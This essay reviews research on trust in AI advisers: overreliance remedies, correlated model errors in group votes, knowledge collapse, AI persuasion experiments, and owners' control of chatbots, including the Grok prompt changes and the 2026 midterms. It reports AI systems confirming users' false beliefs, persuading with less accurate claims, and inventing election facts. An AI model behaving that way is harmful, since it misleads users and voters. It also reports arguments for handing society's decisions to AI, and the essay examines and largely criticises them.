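Remedies are hard to compare across studies that used different tasks and measures. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three in one study of 400 people, using advice from GPT-4o. One group saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third received advice that gave arguments for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves. A control group saw ordinary advice.

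Everyone answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, before and after seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues looked only at cases in which the advice differed from the first answer. The table shows the results for the logic questions. The last column divides the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice, so a ratio of 1 would mean that people couldn't tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice.

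| | Followed helpful advice | Resisted unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

All three remedies helped people resist unhelpful advice in at least some of the tests, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. That result (p = .04) would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three remedies. On the bean jars, no remedy improved the ratio. Leaving the answer unstated raised the share of people who ignored unhelpful advice from 15% to 43%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67% and took people much longer.

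The disclaimer's success is surprising, since it was the same every time and did not indicate which answers were wrong. The benefit may also fade with use. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore constant warnings. Liao and Sundar's warning icon had no such benefit.

Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often the system is right. If people disagree with a system on 100 questions and its advice would help on 50, highlighting leads them to reject nine more pieces of unhelpful advice and seven more pieces of helpful advice, for a net gain of two good decisions. If its advice would help on 90, they reject about two more unhelpful pieces and about 13 more helpful ones, for a net loss of about 11. These figures are only illustrative, because the fall in following helpful advice was not statistically significant. But researchers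 often make half of the advice in experiments wrong, which favours any remedy that makes people more suspicious. As AI systems become more accurate, general suspicion will do more harm, and remedies will need to identify the particular answers that deserve suspicion.

### Whether companies have reason to ship less confident systems

A company that made its chatbot less confident could lose users. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered how much people wanted to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant complained that the system was too "non-committal" to trust. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect, but they did less to prevent mistakes.

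Bo and colleagues' participants gave ordinary advice the highest ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them feel. They rated advice with highlighting significantly lower on all three. The disclaimer was the only remedy that improved appropriate reliance, but it made the advice seem less helpful.

Users value calibration, but much less than confidence. On a four-point scale of usefulness, participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study rated advice labelled high-confidence 2.48 on average and advice labelled low-confidence 1.87, a difference of 0.61. Advice with fitting labels averaged 2.21 and advice with misleading labels 2.09, a difference of 0.12. A company that followed these ratings would gain about five times as much by making its system sound confident as by making its confidence well calibrated.

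These ratings may not predict what people will pay for, because they come from short experiments in which participants had little chance to discover which advice was wrong. A hospital that compares an AI system's readings with later diagnoses can see when the system was confident but wrong, so it has reason to pay for one that reports its uncertainty. Someone who asks a chatbot about swollen ankles usually can't make that comparison.

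Kalai and colleagues' proposal could change companies' incentives without changing what users like. Companies compete for high scores on well-known tests, and if those tests penalised wrong answers, a model could rise in the rankings by declining to guess. But a company could still enter a cautious model and sell a chatbot that sounds more certain, unless the testers examined the version customers use.

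## Whether shared AI advisers make groups more likely to err together

Millions of people consult the same few AI systems, so one system's mistake can mislead many of them at once. This matters most when people pool their judgments, as voters, juries and medical committees do, because pooling improves accuracy only if people make different mistakes.

### How better individuals can make a worse majority

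The classic argument for pooling judgments is Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether a flood barrier would pay for itself, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

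sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k residents out of 101. Now suppose they all follow an AI system that is right 90% of the time. Each resident's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because all 101 votes now repeat a single answer.

The majority also becomes less accurate if only 20 residents follow the system. When the system is right, the majority is right if at least 31 of the other 81 residents are, which is almost certain. When the system is wrong, at least 51 of the 81 must be right, which happens about 33% of the time. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 93%.

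| Residents who follow the system | Average accuracy of a resident | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 30 | 69% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

If a few residents follow the system, the majority becomes slightly more accurate, because those residents vote correctly more often than their neighbours and are too few to decide many votes. Once 30 residents follow the system, the majority is barely more accurate than the system alone.

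Residents who care only about being right themselves have no reason to stop following the shared AI adviser, because their own accuracy would fall to 60% if they did. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses a similar problem in models of hiring, where each firm gains by adopting a shared algorithm but the firms together choose worse candidates. Hedden and Raghavan note that this loss is modest and arises only under particular conditions.

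The result reverses if the adviser is more accurate than the independent majority. An AI system that is right 99% of the time would improve the vote even if everyone followed it. A less accurate system can still help a small group. A majority vote of three independent residents is right only 65% of the time, and it takes about 40 residents to match an adviser that is right 90% of the time.

Pooling residents' independent judgments makes errors more likely if each resident is right less than half the time. If each of 101 residents independently had a 45% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time.

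The argument doesn't apply to decisions that people make separately. Suppose 101 patients each have to decide whether to ring a doctor. On average, 10 will decide wrongly if they follow the system and 40 if they rely on themselves. Patients who ask the same question may all be wrong together, but on average fewer of them will be wrong if they defer to the system.

### Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

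People use different chatbots. Suppose the residents divide evenly among three systems, each right 90% of the time, and follow their advice. If the systems err independently, at least two of the three will be right 97% of the time, so the majority does almost as well as it did without AI. If the systems always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, as it would be if everyone used one system.

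*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

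More recent tests suggest that models still tend to err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Among leading models from different companies, the correlation between errors was 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). It was only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

Such a correlation makes the majority answer less accurate. If the three systems were all right or all wrong together on 42% of questions and erred independently on the rest, their majority would be right about 94% of the time, roughly midway between its accuracy with full independence and with complete correlation.

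A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

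The majority answer of many models can be less accurate than the answer of the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who saw only the votes could not tell which model was right.

Studies have found that different AI models make correlated errors, but the strength of the correlation is less certain. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, but grading their answers differently halved the correlation, from 0.43 to 0.21. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher correlation, 0.77, among three older models' forecasts on 568 questions about future events. Part of that is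 unavoidable, because forecasters who all give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors whatever happens, even if none is biased.

Spiro suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods could explain why the models err together. Such errors can occur without anyone planning them, although an owner or a government could also steer a system's answers deliberately. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's helps, but much less than an independent opinion would.

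### Mistakes that people already shared

The example also assumes that people would err independently without AI, but their errors have never been independent. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that writers who all rely on Google's top results already repeat the same sources, though AI makes this easier.

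*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often three people were all wrong about the same item. When people labelled images, this happened 39 times as often as it would if their errors were independent. When they judged emotions in video clips or forecast events, it happened 2.7 times as often. Forecasters who could see their teammates' predictions were somewhat more likely to be wrong together than forecasters on different teams.

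Shared mistakes can change the result of the vote. Suppose the residents face 100 questions. On 80 of them, each resident has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20, a popular myth reduces that chance to 20%. Residents are right 60% of the time on average, but the majority gets nearly all of the first 80 questions right and nearly all of the last 20 wrong, so it scores about 80%. If everyone followed an AI system that was right 90% of the time, both the residents and the majority would do better.

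Whether AI helps in this way depends on how it answers the 20 questions with myths. A system that repeated every myth and got everything else right would score 80%, the same as the majority. Spiro found that, across five topics, the pattern of models' forecasting errors closely resembled the pattern of errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT appeared (a correlation of 0.87). This suggests that the models learned biases people already had, but five topics are too few to establish it.

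However, AI systems can correct people on some well-known myths. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes work by Costello and colleagues, who asked people to explain why they believed a conspiracy theory and then discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot responded to each person's reasons, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), Corbett tested 375 people who held common misconceptions about psychology. A conversation tailored to the misconception produced a larger immediate drop in belief than a textbook-style correction, though Corbett recommends repeated sessions to sustain the advantage.

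These people were not simply deferring. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes a version of the conspiracy experiment in which the chatbot still called the theory false but gave no evidence or reasoning. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* reports that the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence. It also reports that conversations with AI did not build a lasting ability to spot misinformation, so people might need a chatbot again for the next myth.

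### Groups that use AI without always following it

The best direct test of how a shared adviser affects a group comes from medicine. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 336 medical trainees decide whether 30 chest scans showed cancer. They randomly assigned trainees to get help from an AI system in a short workshop beforehand, during the diagnoses, at both stages or at neither. The system was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%). The researchers then worked out what every possible committee of three trainees would have decided by majority vote.

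| AI help | Average trainee | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnoses only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Help during the diagnoses made both individuals and committees more accurate. It also narrowed the gap between the committees' accuracy and what it would have been with independent errors, although the flood-barrier example might suggest the opposite. A likely reason is that the system corrected mistakes that trainees would otherwise have shared. Help in the workshop alone slightly widened the gap, perhaps because it taught trainees to look for the same things.

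Committees with both kinds of help did better than the system, so the trainees can't always have followed it. Trainees who had help during the diagnoses rejected about two-thirds of the system's wrong answers and at most 23% of its right ones. But the system was wrong on only five scans, so these results are weak evidence of how committees would handle other kinds of mistake.

A group can also keep its judgments separate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI system's answer breaks the tie. The researchers used more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis and fake videos, to calculate how the procedure would have performed. In every dataset, it beat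 giving one person AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

The main reason was that people who received the AI system's answer as advice relied on it too little. When the system was right and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the system 71% of the time, while people who received its answer as advice switched only 34% of the time. When the system was wrong, the procedure did worse than ordinary advice because the second person often made the same mistake as the system. The procedure also takes more work, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

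Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single shared system can have the same advantage if it combines many sources of information. In their simulations of hiring, a shared system that averaged several independent assessments chose better candidates than firms that each used their own. By the same reasoning, an adviser that reported the majority view of 101 independent residents would be right 98% of the time, and everyone could follow it without losing accuracy, as long as the residents kept forming their own views.

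### Whether AI narrows people's ideas

A shared adviser may also affect which options a group considers. Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to a shared system may be that it explores too little. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone, and nobody discovers the mistake. Chatbots that repeatedly suggest the same ideas could similarly keep people from considering others.

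In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They measured similarity on a scale where unrelated responses score about 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones score 1. Responses from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

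Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues had no human responses for comparison. Two people who answer the same request will also use similar words. Even when responses to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, the threshold in the original study. But pairs from the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. When the critics tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses.

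*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that AI models' ideas were less varied than people's in all of them, though the earlier studies used old models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) tested 66 models and concluded that people also had good ideas in areas the models rarely reached, which suggests that AI isn't simply leaving out bad ideas. Having people work with AI did not solve the problem.

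The effect on people resembles the majority-vote example. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from AI made individual stories more creative but made different writers' stories more alike.

How the AI system helps seems to matter. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a model that asked them questions ended up with more varied ideas than they started with. A model that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas in one experiment but not in another.

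### Models of knowledge collapse

The greatest loss could come later, if people who rely on AI stop gathering their own evidence. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a gradual narrowing of what people know and think worth finding out. This can happen without false answers. In an example The Decoder reports, a user asks what causes inflation and a model answers "monetary policy". Someone who hears only that answer may never learn about the other causes.

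In Peterson's simulation, people learn either from the full range of knowledge or from a cheaper AI source that favours common views. When the AI source costs 20% less, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. This figure depends on the simulation's default settings and does not measure any real population. People in the model can prevent this by seeking out rarer knowledge, if they realise how valuable it is.

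*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a different process, in which people's efforts to solve their own problems also add to what everyone knows. For example, a patient who rings her doctor about swollen ankles gets advice and may also alert the doctor to a drug's side effect. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get equally good advice, but nobody else learns from her case. If enough of these reports go missing, the chatbot's advice could eventually get worse too.

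Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, simplify the model. Shared knowledge stops changing when people add as much each year as goes out of date:

long-run knowledge = amount added each year / share that goes out of date each year

If people add 8 units of knowledge a year and 10% of the total goes out of date each year, the total settles at 80 units. If AI leads them to halve their contributions, it settles at 40. It could fall further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own problems, which gives them another reason to stop.

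In the original model, collapse happens only if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. Nobody has measured how sharply people would cut their effort, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important unknown. They also question the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider AI-generated data in an extension of their model and find that some knowledge then survives a collapse.

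The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites. Programmers seem to have contributed less to a shared resource, but they may have done the same reasoning in private chats and spent the time they saved on harder problems.

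Acemoglu and his co-authors show that, in their model, deliberately making AI advice less accurate could sometimes leave people better off in the long run, because they would keep learning for themselves. Kallel and El Louadi regard that as politically unrealistic. In the same model, better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn always help, and they would not require anyone to accept worse advice. A chatbot that told the woman with the swollen ankles how to report a possible side effect would be a small example of this.

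## Who could exploit trust in AI advisers, and what limits them

AI systems can mislead millions of people without anyone intending it, but whoever controls a popular system could also do so on purpose. Some critics worry that epistemic authority is passing to a handful of AI companies. Their argument has four steps:

1. A few companies supply most of the answers people get from AI.
2. Those companies can change their systems' answers centrally.
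3. Users seldom notice the changes.
4. Users' beliefs shift as a result.

The size of the effect depends on all four. Suppose 10% of voters ask a chatbot whom to vote for, and 60% of those use the same one. Suppose its owner secretly slants it, and 10% of those users switch from one candidate to the other. Then 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.10, or 0.6% of all voters, switch. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 1.2 percentage points, enough to decide only a close race. If half of all voters asked a chatbot, the same slant would change the margin by six points.

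### How few companies supply the answers

By some measures, one company dominates the chatbot market. In mid-2025, ChatGPT accounted for about 80% of the visits that chatbots sent to other websites, according to StatCounter. But that measure doesn't count answers people read without clicking a link, and the market may have changed since. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week.

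A company's share of chatbot answers is also much larger than its share of everything people hear. A voter who asks ChatGPT about a candidate may also watch the news and argue with her brother. A dominant chatbot has the most influence on questions that people don't take anywhere else.

### Changing everyone's answers at once

A company can change a chatbot's answers by training the model further or by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. Editing the prompt can take minutes, and the change affects everyone who uses that version.

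The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing the prompts. In July, the published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the instruction and apologised.

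Another change that month was plainly deliberate. Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. According to The New York Times, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version named low fertility rates instead.

These cases show that an owner can change a chatbot's political answers overnight. They also suggest that people quickly notice crude changes. But known cases include only the changes that someone noticed, so we can't use them to estimate how common subtle changes are.

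### Whether users would notice

Suppose a company adjusts a chatbot that favours two parties equally often so that it favours one of them in 55% of its answers. A researcher would need about 1,560 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and someone who asks about an election once or twice could not detect it.

People can also miss a much stronger slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Many did not notice the assistant's slant.

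Users can't reliably catch a slant by comparing answers with other users, because chatbots may answer different people differently. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports on a team studying this. The researchers say it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, but Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, warns voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

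### How far a conversation can move people

AI systems can change people's political opinions when instructed to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by an average of 8.3 points compared with a control group, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

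A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company that trained a chatbot to persuade could therefore make it less accurate without instructing it to make false claims.

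An ordinary update can also change how persuasive a model is. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but differed in their later training. The March 2025 version moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. The study gives no evidence that OpenAI intended this.

AI can now persuade people better than experts can in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 top debaters, each of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human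 persuaders, depending on the group.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to a human's length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Most people can't check so many claims during a conversation, so they may take the quantity of evidence as a sign of its quality.

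These experiments probably overstate the effect of an ordinary chatbot, because the models argued for one side throughout and no opponent replied. People who change a rating also may not change their vote. However, AI systems raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so they can influence behaviour too. Each conversation was also short, whereas someone may consult the same chatbot for years.

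### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations, and two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, but that would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

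These mostly measure what could happen. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. They consider this a minimum, because people who later regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with people, and rarely by making things up outright. For example, some users thought that intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude confirmed it. Critics of concentrated authority describe a different danger, in which the false belief comes from the company rather than the user.

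A few users treated Claude like an autocratic leader. They called it "Master", asked permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew best. Some of this was role-play, but conversations in which users gave Claude more authority were also more likely to show signs of actual harm. This correlation does not show that the deference caused the harm.

Companies could profit from this kind of influence without planning to. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse. The risky conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. Different people may have begun leaving ratings.

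### Whether providers gain by provoking uncertainty

If uncertain people support strong leaders, a leader has a reason to make people uncertain. Kincaid cites Peter Marris's argument that people use uncertainty as a resource to gain power over others. An AI provider might do the same by making users doubt themselves and then offering answers.

In *Identity and Intergroup Leadership*, Hohman, Hogg and Bligh (2010) tested what happens when a leader's words create uncertainty. They gave 125 American students a speech by President George W. Bush and told them to focus either on the parts that made them feel uncertain or on those that made them feel certain. Students who focused on the uncertain parts identified more strongly with their own political party. Among Democrats, uncertainty also weakened identification with the nation.

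Bush's speech pushed Democrats closer to the party that opposed him, so provoking uncertainty may help someone other than the person who provokes it. A chatbot that unsettled its users might likewise send them to a doctor, a priest or a rival chatbot.

Uncertain language may also make the speaker less popular. In Kincaid's experiment with democratic and autocratic candidates, average support on a nine-point scale was 4.4 for candidates who used uncertain language and 5.0 for those who did not. The language failed to make students doubt themselves, so the difference may only mean that they disliked gloomy candidates.

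None of the research described here shows an AI provider deliberately making users uncertain to increase their reliance on it. In Sharma and colleagues' findings, Claude's most common fault was instead making people too sure of what they already believed. Good evidence of the strategy would be a company finding in an internal test that replies that raised doubts brought users back more often, and keeping those replies for that reason.

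Providers can still benefit from uncertainty they did not create. Someone who has just lost a job or a marriage has more questions to ask, and Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations were more common among users who seemed vulnerable. A chatbot may also lower people's confidence just by disagreeing with them, as happened in Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

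The November 2026 US midterm elections show how far the argument applies to a real decision. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. AP-NORC called these numbers "few".

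Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, cite a higher figure from a National Conference on Citizenship survey, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The difference may come from the wording, since "election information" could include much more than candidates and ballot issues.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that researchers at Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

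If 21% of adults each asked one question about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 36% of the answers contained an error, then roughly 8% of adults would have received an answer with an error. Far fewer would have voted differently, because some errors are trivial and some people check. The 21% also includes people who only planned to use AI and may never have done so.

Schaul and Duncan's team at The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, covering every county in the country. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

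Mistakes like these don't show that anyone was trying to control voters. A company that wanted to help one party would gain little from an invented Senate race. Even when tests find errors or slant, they can't establish whether anyone intended them.

Someone who wanted to influence an election could try to slant which candidate a chatbot recommends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a case in which Claude recommended voting for Karen Bass, the incumbent mayor of Los Angeles, over Nithya Raman, a member of the city council. According to the article, voters see chatbots as nonpartisan researchers, which would make a deliberate slant more effective because people would not expect one.

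The Washington Post's test also suggests that someone could influence voters without controlling a chatbot. Many errors came from websites with wrong information that seemed to be AI-generated. A campaign or a foreign government could publish such pages on purpose and wait for chatbots to repeat them. Voters might then use the same chatbots to check the claims. In a poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, wanted it for fact-checking.

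### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Later that month, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it is irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the evidence shows they are safer than human drivers.

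Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

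Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals objected to giving up control to AI, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He argued that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security, just as it should not accept an autocrat who made decisions faster. In his view, Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of talking about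 human control without changing what they were building.

Axios stood by its report. According to Castro, Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic, presumably the ones Axios had quoted.

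Amodei and his rivals all publicly reject government by AI. The argument Mills attributes to Anthropic employees is the case for reasonable deference applied on a larger scale. It works well for driving, where everyone wants to avoid crashes and can count them, but less well for deciding how much to tax the rich, because people disagree about what that decision should achieve and have a claim to take part in it even if they choose badly.

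Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to cases between driving and taxation. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system which drugs it should pay for, and the minister signs every recommendation. The system has only completed a task, and the minister can still refuse. But if nobody in the ministry can judge the recommendations any more, the minister has little basis for using that power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science, even though nobody has formally put machines in charge.

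### Competition and open-weight models

Users who distrust one chatbot can try another, and rival companies have a reason to publicise each other's failures. If two equally popular chatbots slanted their answers in opposite directions by the same amount, their effects on an election could cancel out.

But competition protects people only against faults they notice, and rival systems tend to share some mistakes. It also gives companies a reason to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that users may reward a chatbot for confirming a false belief. Competition should therefore discourage owners from pushing unpopular views, but it does much less to stop a chatbot from flattering its users.

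Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because a developer can't alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. A newspaper or a trade union could run a fixed version, but most people would still have to trust whoever ran it for them.

The same models also give more people the means to manipulate. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, a version of GPT-4o, then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because the method relied on GPT-4o to pick the replies, people could not yet use it with open-weight models alone.

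Persuasion may also depend on who can afford the best system. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2026 that campaigns with the most capable AI could defeat rivals with better arguments. Open-weight models would reduce that advantage if they remained nearly as capable as the best closed models.

### Audits and disclosure

Outside testers can see patterns that individual users miss, as The Washington Post and Forum AI both did before the midterms. A tester who put the same few thousand questions to each chatbot every week could also detect a change too small for any single user to notice.

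Even such a tester may not see what voters see, because a chatbot may answer differently on its website, in the interface for developers and for different users. The results also apply only to the version the company was running on the day of the test.

Publishing system prompts helps outsiders find out why answers changed. In July 2025, for example, anyone could read Grok's instruction about politically incorrect claims. But training can also change a model's opinions, and a published prompt doesn't show those changes.

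Governments can require AI companies to disclose information, but they may also want to influence what the models say. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Companies could show neutrality partly by disclosing system prompts and other documents. Disclosure gives buyers useful information, but the order also lets the government judge what counts as neutral, which gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to agree with the government's view.

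### Wider access to expertise

Anyone setting limits on AI advisers also has to consider what people would do without them. Before chatbots, a voter who wanted an expert's view of a ballot measure usually had to rely on a newspaper, a party leaflet or a well-informed friend, any of which could also be slanted. People with money and connections could ask a lawyer. Chatbots give almost everyone a source that can explain a measure in plain language and answer follow-up questions.

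This matters most where other sources are poor. For example, a voter might have to choose between four school board candidates in a town that no longer has a newspaper. Without help, she might leave that part of the ballot blank or pick a familiar surname. A chatbot's summary of the candidates' records could improve her choice even if it contained a few mistakes. She has much less reason to rely on the chatbot for the address of her polling place, because her county's election office can give her that.
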